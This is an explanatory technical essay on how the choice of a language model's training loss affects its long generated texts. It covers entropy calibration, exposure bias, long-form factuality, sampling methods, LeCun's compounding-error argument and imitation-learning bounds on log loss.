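# Choosing the prediction loss of a language model to shape the long texts it generates

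## How short prediction losses relate to long generated texts

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers train it to predict the next small piece of a passage that someone has already written, given what comes before. People then use the trained model to write much longer texts, such as whole answers, articles and computer programs. During training, a formula called the loss assigns a penalty to each prediction, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, often billions of them) to reduce the average penalty. Developers choose the loss, so they might reasonably ask whether some choice of it would make the long texts coherent, accurate, varied or harmless, even though training only scores short predictions.

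### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

The small pieces are tokens. Most common English words are single tokens, and rarer words split into several. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. It computes a score for every token in the vocabulary based on the preceding text (the context), then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. Its imaginary model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

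Sampling turns these probabilities into text. The program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. If it draws "all", for example, the textbook's model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The program repeats these steps until it draws a special end marker or reaches a length limit. The number of tokens generated is the horizon, written H. A text of 2,000 tokens takes 2,000 draws. The program never deletes a token, so the model can correct a mistake only by writing a correction later in the text.

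In practice, few people sample directly from the model's raw probabilities. Always choosing the most likely token gives generic and repetitive text, while sampling from the full distribution gives odd sentences, because the many rare tokens together hold a sizeable share of the probability. A common compromise is to divide the scores by a number, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. Such adjustments are made after training, so they change the long text without changing the loss.

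### Log loss, one token at a time and over a whole text

The standard loss is log loss, also known as cross-entropy. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. Suppose the original passage continues with "all the fish". The first two probabilities below come from the textbook, and the third is made up for the example.

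| Token | Probability, given the text before it | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.821 |
| the | 0.77 | 0.261 |
| fish | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| all three together | 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.50 = 0.169 | 1.775 |

The probability of the three tokens together is the product of the three separate probabilities; this is the chain rule of probability. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the three losses add up to the log loss of the whole continuation. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove the general statement: the average next-token loss, times the length of the document, equals minus the expected log probability of the document. A trainer who minimises one minimises the other. In that sense the loss is already about long texts. (Whether training on it also produces a model that plans or steers its text, the subject of Johannes Treutlein's discussion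 of training goals, is a separate question.)

The equivalence does not account for computation. Cao and Vempala show why this matters with documents of the form "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ...". A program that can compose the document in any order can choose the primes, multiply them and then write everything down. A model that writes from left to right could describe the same distribution of documents, but it has to factor the number, which computer scientists believe is infeasible once the numbers are large enough.

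### What the lowest possible log loss means

Suppose that after some context, people write "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an expected log loss of 0.61. This is the lowest possible loss, and it equals the entropy of the human text, the uncertainty that remains even with perfect prediction. A model that assigns 90% to "yes" has an expected log loss of 0.76. The excess of 0.15 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the expected number of extra bits needed to encode samples from one distribution with a code designed for the other (bits, if the logarithms are to base 2). Log loss also equals entropy plus KL divergence for whole documents. Because the entropy does not depend on the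 model, training lowers log loss only by reducing the KL divergence, apart from any gain from memorising the training texts.

A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the true ones. Many sensible-looking losses are not proper scoring rules. One example is one minus the probability the model gave to the actual token. If the next token is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" the other 30%, predicting those probabilities gives an average loss of 0.42, while predicting "yes" with 100% probability gives only 0.30. Training on this loss would push the model toward the 100% prediction, and "no" would disappear from the texts it generates.

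KL divergence also depends on which distribution it averages over. Log loss averages over texts that people wrote, so it heavily penalizes a model for ruling out something people do write, but barely penalizes it for giving a little probability to something nobody writes. If a model matches human next-token probabilities except that it diverts 1% to gibberish, its divergence is about 0.01 per token when measured on human text, but infinite when measured on the model's own output, because the model sometimes produces a token that people never would.

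### Human context in training, generated context in use

After scoring the prediction that follows "thanks for", training discards the prediction, adds the real next word to the context and moves on to the next position. This is called teacher forcing, and it means that every prediction in training starts from real text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) contrasts this with generation. In training, the model predicts a single token after a true context, whereas in generation each token it produces becomes part of the context for later ones. One strange token early on can leave the model continuing a kind of text that was not in its training data.

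*Generalization in Generation* (2019) points out that teacher forcing follows from the chain rule. The probability of "fish" in the table is its probability after the document's own first two words. If the model's words replace those two, the prediction losses no longer sum to the log loss of the document, and the equivalence no longer holds in its simple form.

A model with exactly the true probabilities would do no worse when it switched from continuing human text to continuing its own, because the two would have the same distribution. Any harm from the switch comes from the error that remains after training, and researchers disagreed for years about how large that harm was. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, compared continuations of human-written openings with continuations of openings the model had generated. They found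 a limited loss of quality that did not seem to grow along the text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) concluded instead that errors do accumulate in models trained with teacher forcing.

Newer measurements on larger models support the view that uncertainty grows over long generated texts, at least for base models, which are trained only to predict text. Cao and colleagues sampled continuations of up to 1,024 tokens from four model families, the largest with around 70 billion parameters. The models' average uncertainty per token rose as the generated text got longer, while their log loss on human text at the same positions stayed level or fell slightly. Theorems on error accumulation allow such a drift when log loss is low. A trainer who monitored only log loss on human text, the usual measure, would therefore have missed the rise.

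### Why length matters

Suppose that each token has a 0.05% chance of starting a fabricated claim, independently of all the others. A text of H tokens is then free of fabrications with probability 0.9995^H, which is 90% at 200 tokens, 37% at 2,000 and under 1% at 10,000. The probability falls to 50% at about 1,390 tokens. Cutting the error rate tenfold raises the figure for 10,000 tokens to 61%, but about two texts in five still contain a fabrication.

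If human texts contained no fabrications and the model were otherwise perfect, the same defect would add 0.0005 to the log loss per token. Hardly anyone would notice that in an average, given that the three tokens in the table averaged 0.59. Over 10,000 tokens, though, it adds up to 5, which is exactly the negative logarithm of that final probability of under 1%. The document's total log loss therefore reflects the whole defect, even though the per-token average barely changes.

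Independence and the constant rate are both assumptions, examined later. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same formula, notes that Yann LeCun made similar simplifications, and then tests the formula. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running sum, looking up one word and adding its number at each turn. Accuracy per turn fell as the turns went by, and it fell further when the researchers planted wrong answers in the history. Larger models were no less affected by the planted errors. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes.

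The error rate also depends on what each step requires. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter that only adds one stays accurate where the running sum fails. Both experiments use artificial tasks, and neither gives an error rate for prose. But they suggest that the constant-rate figures are too optimistic for a model that builds on its own mistakes. The figures would be too pessimistic for a model that catches its mistakes, because the formula treats every mistake as permanent.

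### How common the desired property is in the training texts

Nearly all published text is grammatical, so a model close to the human distribution will write grammatically without being prompted to. Cao and Vempala make this precise by treating a property as a "distinguisher", a test that takes a stretch of text and returns yes or no. If a simple enough test can tell the model's text from human text, a somewhat larger model could reach a lower log loss. Further training on the ordinary loss therefore favours properties like grammar.

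Only some of the training text is accurate and civil, and a model trained to predict that text learns to reproduce the rest too. If a fifth of the texts on a subject repeat a false claim, a perfect predictor will repeat it in a fifth of the texts it generates on that subject. A model that dropped the claim would have a worse log loss. Jurafsky and Martin give a similar example, in which a model that sees enough sentences beginning "The professor said that he" might learn to associate professors only with male pronouns. Training to a lower loss does not remove such patterns, because predicting them lowers the loss.

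Some properties are very rare in existing text. Hardly any 10,000-token reports, for example, contain only true statements, each with an accurate note of how certain it is. The model has almost no examples of such properties to imitate, so the trainer has to write some or find a way to judge the model's attempts. A few examples may not be enough to determine how the model behaves in other settings. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting, because infinitely many functions fit the same training data but differ elsewhere.

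Which of these groups a property belongs to can depend on the length of the text. Having no false statements is common for a 50-token paragraph but rare for a book, so a trainer who wants "accuracy" should specify the length of text over which they want it.

### Four things a trainer can change

The trainer can replace the logarithm with another scoring rule, proper or not, to change which errors the loss penalizes most. The model still predicts the next token of a human text.

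The trainer can also change what the model has to predict. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, survey methods that predict several tokens at once, a plan, or an internal representation of later text. They attribute many weaknesses, including error accumulation, to next-token prediction itself. That seems too strong, because by the chain rule, a model that met the next-token objective exactly would also match the distribution of whole documents. A better argument for changing the target is that real models fall short of this optimum, and a different target might change where they fall short.

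A third choice is the training data. Trainers can filter the corpus, weight some texts more heavily than others, or attach labels to them. For example, instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer questions and follow requests, keeps log loss but replaces the general corpus with instructions paired with suitable responses. AISI calls data "the most accessible and acceptable lever" for shaping what a model learns.

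The last question is whose text supplies the context. A trainer can train the model on text it generated itself, which removes the mismatch between training and use. But once the generated text departs from the human text, there is no human next token to compare the model's prediction with, so the trainer needs another way to judge what the model writes. In preference training, for example, people mark which of two continuations they prefer, and the trainer uses those choices, often through reinforcement learning, to make continuations like the preferred ones more probable.

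## Defining the property and measuring it along the text

To choose a loss that shapes long texts, one first needs a way to score them. The score has to apply to the whole text, because a property like freedom from contradiction depends on more than one token. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) use a general form of such a score, a function f that assigns a number to a complete text. They compare the average of f over human texts with its average over texts sampled from the model. For example, f might count repeated phrases or give the share of factual claims that are true.

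An average score does not show where a text goes wrong. A model that writes 900 good tokens and then 100 bad ones has a different fault from a model that is slightly bad throughout, so it helps to record the score at each position too. Human writing may also change over the course of a text, so the comparison at each position should use human texts of the same length. The human score is a sensible target for variety but only a reference point for accuracy, where a trainer may well want the model to do better.

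The trainer should also fix the sampling method in advance, because it can have a very large effect on the score. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* used ChatGPT-5 to compare stories generated with several sampling methods against stories from one reference method. The stories won between 0% and 58% of the comparisons, depending only on the sampling method. A trainer who picked a new temperature for each loss would not know which change had helped.

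### Repetition, variety and coherence

Self-BLEU, a common measure of variety, is the average overlap in short word sequences between each generated text and the others. A lower score means more variety. In the same story experiment, human stories scored about 1.55. Two common sampling methods (top-p and min-p, explained below) scored 1.92 and 2.12, so their stories resembled one another more than the human stories did. Sampling at a temperature of 1.5 scored 0.69, apparently the most varied, but those stories were nearly always gibberish and won none of their comparisons, so a variety score means little without a quality score.

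Self-BLEU compares texts with each other, so it does not detect repetition within a single text. Entropy, the model's average uncertainty per token, is better for that because it drops sharply when a text falls into a loop and the next token becomes almost certain. Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts from one model's continuations of Wikipedia articles into 32 groups by entropy. The lowest group contained a long numbered list of tropical storms and passages copied from the training data. Excerpts in the middle, at about 2.5 nats per token (a nat is the unit of entropy based on natural logarithms), read like an encyclopedia but were not always accurate. Those near 5 nats and above were incoherent. MAUVE, a score for how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones, also fell when entropy was too high or too low.

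The exponential of entropy is easier to picture than entropy itself because it is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) calls this the "branching factor". An entropy of 2.5 nats corresponds to about 12 plausible tokens, and 5 nats to about 148.

Coherence over a long text is harder to measure. A story in which a dead character returns without explanation can have ordinary entropy and a good Self-BLEU score. A person or a model has to read the story to find such faults.

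### Factual accuracy, one claim at a time

Measures of long-form factuality break a text into short statements and check each one. FActScore, an early version, checks them against a single Wikipedia page, so it rejects true statements that appear only on other pages. SAFE checks them with repeated Google searches. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a method called BAFE, which tries Wikipedia first and runs one Google search for whatever remains unsupported. The paper compares all three with human annotators on 786 statements from biographies. FActScore agreed with the annotators' majority verdict 70% of the time, SAFE 84% and BAFE 89%. BAFE took about 7 minutes and cost about 7 cents per response, against 29 minutes and 49 cents for SAFE.

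All three measure precision, the share of a text's statements that have support. A text can score perfectly by saying very little, and the score does not show what the text left out.

Zhao and colleagues used BAFE to test biographies of 183 people written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, varying only the requested length. Precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. On 140 other subjects, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. These drops are smaller than BAFE's own error rate, so the trend is reliable only if BAFE errs equally often on short and long texts. It may err more often on long ones, because longer biographies contain more obscure details and BAFE counts a statement as false if its searches find no support.

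Precision in the same biographies fell with position, from 97.1% in the first sentence to 92.0% in the second. The text after the first sentence contained about 60 statements and had a precision of 90.8%, so the average biography had five or six unsupported statements there. A model can therefore reach about 90% precision and still be far from producing texts with no false statements.

### Model judges on long texts

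When a quality can't be broken into checkable statements, researchers usually ask a language model which of two texts is better. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which such judges favoured longer responses. Because of this bias, a training loss that only made texts longer would look like an improvement. A common correction is the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the difference in length. The correction changed nothing in the story experiment, and it lowered the best method's win rate on news summaries only from 56% to 55%.

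Length control does not help if the judge overlooks parts of the text. Zhao and colleagues also cite a finding that models use information in the middle of a long input less well. That finding comes from tasks other than judging, but a judge with the same weakness could miss a contradiction halfway through a report. A single verdict on a pair of texts also doesn't show where one is better than the other. The trainer can learn something about this by having the judge compare short passages from the same position in each text, but then the judge cannot see contradictions between distant passages.

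### Entropy calibration

Entropy needs neither a judge nor a search engine, and researchers have taken it further through this procedure than any other property. The idea comes from Braverman and colleagues. They set f to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives to the complete text, and average it in two ways:

- over texts sampled from the model, which gives the entropy of its generations, H;
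- over texts written by people, which gives its log loss, L.

A model is entropy calibrated if H = L, meaning that it assigns its own texts the same log probability, on average, as human texts. The calibration error is H − L, usually divided by the number of tokens. Real models are not calibrated in this sense, even though matching averages is a weak requirement that a model could meet by writing loops half the time and gibberish the other half.

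Braverman and colleagues tested four models of the time. For GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the exponential of the log loss was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on the model's own long generations, so the number of plausible next words grew from about 24 to 61. This number also rose for the other three models, with the smallest increase from 28.1 to 34.7.

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on much larger models. They used 19 base models from four families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and Pythia (0.4 to 12 billion). Each model received the first 128 tokens of a human text, plus the prompt or problem statement where there was one, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The human texts were 5,000 examples from each of three datasets: Wikipedia articles, stories from an online writing forum, and solutions to programming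 contests. The drift described earlier appeared in all three datasets, with entropy per token rising while log loss on human text did not.

On prose, the large models drifted almost as fast as the small ones. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law, with calibration error proportional to model size raised to an exponent. An exponent of 0 means size makes no difference, and a more negative one means error falls faster as models grow. In their introduction, they report exponents of about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. In the results section, they split these by model family, reporting about 0 for prose and −0.2 for code in the two older families (Llama 2 and Pythia), and about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code in the two newer ones.

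If training data grows in proportion to model size, an exponent of −0.10 means that ten times more data lowers the error by about a fifth. Reducing the error tenfold would take 10^10 times more data, so a developer who now trains on ten trillion tokens would need 10^23, which is infeasible. At −0.33, a tenfold reduction would take about a thousand times more data. Scale might therefore eventually fix the drift in code, but probably not in prose. The newer model families did better than the older ones, and Cao and colleagues suspect that this comes from a late training stage on cleaner, less varied text. They could not check, because only Pythia's developers have published their training details.

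*LLM Probability Concentration* appears to contradict the upward drift. It reports that the branching factor of Llama-3-70B fell as its outputs grew longer, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. The tasks may account for some of the difference. They included exam questions, whose answers narrow towards a conclusion, whereas a Wikipedia article can go on to almost anything. Differences in sampling could matter too, since any method that removes unlikely tokens lowers entropy. A falling branching factor is also hard to interpret without comparing it to the log loss on human text at the same positions.

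### How one rare token can derail a text

Cao and colleagues explain the slow improvement with a simple model. A program reads m training tokens and counts how often each distinct token appears. Token frequencies follow a power law, so the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. The program then generates text by sampling from the tokens it has seen. If it produces a token that it saw only once in training, it switches permanently to a "derailed" distribution, whose entropy is higher by a constant C.

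If each step has probability q of producing such a token, the chance that the text has derailed after t steps is about qt, as long as qt is small. The expected entropy therefore rises linearly, from H₀ to H₀ + qtC. The total excess entropy over a text of L tokens is qC × L(L − 1)/2, so doubling the length roughly quadruples it. If q is 0.05%, about 40% of texts derail within 1,024 tokens.

More training data makes some rare tokens familiar, but it also brings in new ones. In the simple model, q falls as m^(1/α − 1). The exponent is −1/3 when α is 1.5. For ordinary prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and extra data barely reduces q. Real language models do far more than count tokens, but Cao and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to rare concepts, which a large model might memorise from one document and later produce.

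| Dataset | α measured from token frequencies | Predicted scaling exponent | Measured, older families | Measured, newer families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | +0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The match is encouraging but not strong evidence. The prediction for Wikipedia has the wrong sign for the newer families, and the formula does not strictly apply there, because it assumes an infinite vocabulary and a power law with α below 1 cannot be a probability distribution over one. That leaves one contrast, between prose and code, which differ in many other ways. Cao and colleagues call for more datasets. The argument also relies heavily on the assumption that a derailed text never recovers.

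### Separating a model's own errors from length

A score can worsen along the text for several reasons. The model may be reacting to its own earlier mistakes, or it may handle any long context badly, even one without mistakes. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to control what the context contains.

Sinha and colleagues did this with the running-sum task. They count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, so an early mistake does not automatically make later turns wrong. They edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the previous answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history is fully correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn comes from length. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises comes from the errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning.

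Larger models handled length better, and those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers in their context were correct. Size did not reduce self-conditioning, though. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is a downside of learning from examples in the context, because a model that learns a task that way will also learn a pattern of mistakes. Removing the old answers from the context reduced the problem, but asking the model to check its own work did not fully solve it.

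The experiment does not show why models that reason before answering avoided this effect, even when every previous answer was wrong. Their reinforcement learning may have weakened the tendency to continue whatever pattern the context contains. Another possible reason is that the program deletes earlier reasoning from the history, so the model reasons from scratch at each turn.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on prose and got a different result. They took the first sentence of each GPT-4o biography, changed its facts (moving Harrison Ford's birthday by a year and a day, for instance) and let the model continue. Precision in the second sentence was 91.5% after the altered opening and 92.0% after the original. Over all the later sentences, it was slightly higher after the altered opening, at 91.2% against 90.8%. A statement was slightly more likely to be unsupported if the one before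 it was, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the effect vanished after that. Length alone did not explain the decline either. When the model wrote a 200-word section on someone's career, precision stayed near 92.5% whether the preceding section had 100 words or 400.

Their explanation is that the model runs out of facts it has learned. Precision was 2 to 3 percentage points higher when 400 words covered two parts of a person's life than when they covered only one. If this is right, training the model to recover from its own errors would do little for accuracy in such texts. Letting it stop sooner or look things up would help more.

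The two results are compatible. Sinha and colleagues filled the history with errors of one kind, in a format the model had to continue. Zhao and colleagues planted one wrong sentence, and a wrong birthday has little bearing on which films an actor made. Neither experiment covers a 5,000-word argument in which later steps rely on earlier ones. Such an argument is probably more like the running sum, though this is a guess.

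### Truncated sampling, instruction tuning and the cost in variety

People stop texts from derailing by removing unlikely tokens before drawing each token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the highest one. In the textbook's four-word example, the probabilities of the three most likely words add up to 0.92, so top-p sampling with p = 0.9 removes the fourth, "that", and rescales the probabilities of the other three to add up to 1.

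However, people sometimes write "that", and truncation sets its probability to zero, so the log loss of any human text containing it becomes infinite. Lowering the temperature has a similar but milder effect. Suppose the four probabilities are exactly right, so entropy and log loss are both 1.21. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the entropy to 0.94 and raises the log loss to 1.32. Cao and colleagues use log loss on human text as their measure of variety because it penalizes leaving out words that people use.

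Temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 produced the same tradeoff in real models, lowering entropy and raising log loss. The temperature that brought calibration error to zero was similar for small and large models, which fits the finding that size barely affects the drift on prose. This may also explain why people still truncate the output of large models about as heavily as that of small ones. The loss of variety matters most when someone draws many samples to find one good answer or generates text to train another model.

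Instruction tuning similarly lowered entropy and raised log loss in the Qwen2.5 family, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy. This helps explain how chat models can write long, coherent answers even though their base models drift. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes the same pattern in terms of branching factor. Tuning concentrates probability on a few continuations early in the text, and writing out reasoning extends this concentration to later positions.

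The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. In the Llama 3 family, instruction tuning appeared to make calibration worse, but Cao and colleagues suspect this result came from a fault in how their software split the text into tokens. Log loss may also overstate how much variety a tuned model has lost. A chat model that writes in its own style gives low probability to Wikipedia prose, even if its answers in that style are quite varied.

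### Calibrating without raising log loss

Braverman and colleagues showed that the trade-off can be avoided in principle. Their method raises the model's probability for each complete text to a fixed power and rescales the results to sum to one. With the best choice of power, entropy matches log loss, and log loss gets no worse. Rescaling is difficult because it requires a sum over every possible text, and there are 10^5120 possible texts with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 1,024 positions.

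Cao and colleagues found an approximation that works token by token. For each candidate, it considers the future entropy F, the model's total expected uncertainty over the rest of the text if it chooses that candidate. The adjusted probability is proportional to

p^(1 + α) × e^(−αF),

where p is the original probability and α is now a weight for that position, unrelated to the α of the power law. Take two equally likely tokens, one of which leads to a continuation with 20 more nats of uncertainty. With α = 0.1, that token ends up about 14% as likely as the other. A lower temperature would treat the two alike. The procedure can thus suppress the tokens that lead to gibberish while sparing harmless rare ones.

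The trainer works backwards from the last position. At each position, they choose the α that gives the lowest log loss on human text, then train a predictor of future entropy for use one position earlier. Since α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, the best α cannot raise the log loss. Cao and colleagues prove that the remaining calibration error per token is small if the predictors are accurate and each choice of α is close to optimal.

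The result shows that stability and variety are compatible, but the method cannot be run in practice as written. It needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, each trained on many sampled continuations. With 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 100 million predictors. It is also untested whether a network can predict future entropy accurately enough.

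*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* proposes EPIC, a related method that needs less computation because it looks only four tokens ahead and skips candidates that could not be selected in the random draw. Its designers estimate that it needs about four entropy calculations per generated token. In their tests, the entropy of the generated text stayed close to the target, while top-k, top-p and min-p sampling missed it even after tuning. EPIC's stories had the 58% win rate mentioned above and matched human stories on Self-BLEU. The mathematical guarantee covers only the few tokens that follow a human-written context. Only experiments support EPIC for contexts that the model has written itself, where the drift occurs.

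## What next-token log loss guarantees about long texts

The entropy measurements describe particular models, but a trainer choosing a loss also needs to know what a low log loss guarantees about any model's long texts. The best-known answer, a short calculation, suggests that a low log loss guarantees very little.

### LeCun's argument that errors multiply

In his 2024 Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, Yann LeCun pictured all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. The earlier example of fabricated claims uses the same formula. LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the claim at a New York University seminar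 in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether real errors are independent and impossible to recover from. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

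Dropping the assumption that errors are independent doesn't by itself refute LeCun's argument. Let e₁ be the probability that the first token leaves the tree of correct answers, e₂ the probability that the second does if the first did not, and so on. The probability of a correct text is then exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)...(1 − e_H), however the errors depend on one another. The result therefore depends on how these probabilities change along the text. If they stay at 0.05%, fewer than 1% of 10,000-token texts are correct. If they stay at 0.05% for 100 tokens and then fall in inverse proportion to position, reaching 0.005% at token 1,000, about 76% are correct. If they rise, as they did in the running-sum experiments of Sinha and colleagues, fewer long texts are correct than LeCun's formula predicts.

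A commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. Suppose each token has a 0.05% chance of introducing a mistake, and each later token has a 1% chance of correcting it. In the long run, the text is free of uncorrected mistakes at about 95% of positions, no matter how long it gets. This is good enough for someone who only needs the final answer to a calculation, but less helpful to someone who wants a report with no false statements, unless the model can go back and delete them.

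Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that some tokens are more likely to be wrong than others. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. In their model, a text has k of these key tokens, each with error rate e_key, and the other tokens have a much lower error rate that approaches zero as context accumulates. The probability that the whole text is correct is then roughly (1 − e_key)^k.

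The probability depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with the length of the text. With e_key at 1% and 10,000 tokens, the probability is 82% if k stays at 20 for texts of any length, 37% if k is the square root of the length, and about 0.01% if k is 9% of the length. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that k grows more slowly than the text, but the 9% figure is a share of tokens. If that share stays the same in longer texts, the probability still decays exponentially, only more slowly. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so their model shows that LeCun's conclusion need not hold, but not whether it holds for real language models.

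Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, formally state the multiplying-errors argument for prompts with only one correct response. They also give the standard reply, that a sufficiently expressive next-token predictor can represent any distribution of texts. That reply doesn't cover what training on log loss will find, which is the subject of the theorems below.

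### A guarantee that does not depend on length

Older theory from imitation learning offers some support for LeCun's worry. In imitation learning, a program learns to act from recordings of an expert, such as a driver. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's next action. Next-token prediction is behaviour cloning with human writers as the experts. The older analysis measures how often the program's action differs from the expert's and multiplies this rate by the number of steps, because one mistake can lead the program into situations absent from the recordings.

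Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that this factor of H cannot be removed in general when the loss simply counts wrong actions. They then prove that log loss does better. In their setting, a trainer has n texts by human writers and a list of candidate models, written Π, with |Π| entries. The trainer picks the candidate with the lowest log loss on those texts. If the true distribution of human texts is on the list, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

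D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

Here D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the chosen model's distribution of whole texts and the human one. It is the sum, over all possible texts, of the squared difference between the square roots of the text's two probabilities. D² is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no text in common. For the earlier "yes" and "no" example, with true probabilities of 70% and 30% and predictions of 90% and 10%, D² is 0.066 and D is 0.26.

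This distance is useful because it limits the loss of quality. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that, for any way of scoring texts from 0 to 1, the model's average score is at most D below the human average. In the "yes" and "no" example, a score that gives 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes" averages 0.3 for people and 0.1 for the model. The drop of 0.2 is within the limit of 0.26.

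Suppose log(|Π|/δ) is 50 and the trainer has 10,000 texts. Then D² is at most 0.01, so D is at most 0.1. If 90% of human texts pass some test of coherence, at least 80% of the model's texts pass it, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 100,000.

The theorem's bound does not depend on text length because the proof treats each text as a single draw. Take a wrong candidate at distance D from the truth, and divide its probability for a human text by the true probability. The square root of this ratio averages exactly 1 − D²/2. Over n independent texts, the product of these square roots averages at most e^(−nD²/2), so the chance that the candidate fits the training texts at least as well as the truth does is also at most e^(−nD²/2). The chance that any of the |Π| candidates at distance D or more does so is at most |Π|e^(−nD²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives the theorem.

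The bound is much too loose to use for real networks. A network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(112 billion) possible settings, so log |Π| is about 78 billion. Ten trillion training tokens would make ten billion texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the bound on D² would be about 16, even though D² cannot exceed 2. To guarantee a D of at most 0.1, the trainer would need about 16 trillion texts.

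Counting every setting is crude, because many settings give almost the same predictions. For simple linear models with d parameters, Foster and colleagues obtain a D² of d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Even if that rate held for large networks, 7 billion parameters and 10 billion texts would give a D² of 0.7, which is still too high for a strong guarantee.

The theorem also assumes that the training texts are independent and that the trainer finds the candidate with the lowest loss. The model must use the same parameters at every position, as current language models do. With separate parameters for each position, log |Π| grows with the length of the text, and so does the bound. The score must also stay between 0 and 1. A count of mistakes can be as high as H, so the same D of 0.1 would allow up to 100 extra mistakes in a text of 1,000 tokens.

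Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction by training networks to imitate other networks of the same design, which guaranteed that a perfect imitator existed. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, imitators did no worse over longer runs. In the task closest to writing, the model received a sequence of three kinds of brackets and had to close them all in the correct order. The imitators fell further behind the expert as these sequences got longer. The researchers attribute this to the expert becoming more complex, since the size of its weights also rose with length. This explanation fits the theorem, in which a larger log |Π| requires more training texts. The result also shows that "independent of length" applies only if longer texts don't need a more complex model, which is doubtful for an argument or a novel.

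### When no available model matches human text

Probably no setting of a real network reproduces human writing exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues study log loss in this case, known as misspecification. Let ε² be the squared Hellinger distance between human text and the best available candidate. They construct cases in which minimizing log loss, even with unlimited data, selects a candidate whose squared distance from human text is at least ε²H, up to a constant factor and a ceiling.

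With ε² = 0.0001, the best candidate would lower a quality score by at most 0.01 at any length. The candidate that log loss selects could be at a squared distance of about 0.1 for texts of 1,000 tokens and about 1 for texts of 10,000, up to constants. A squared distance of 0.1 limits the drop in quality to about 0.32, but a squared distance of 1 barely limits it.

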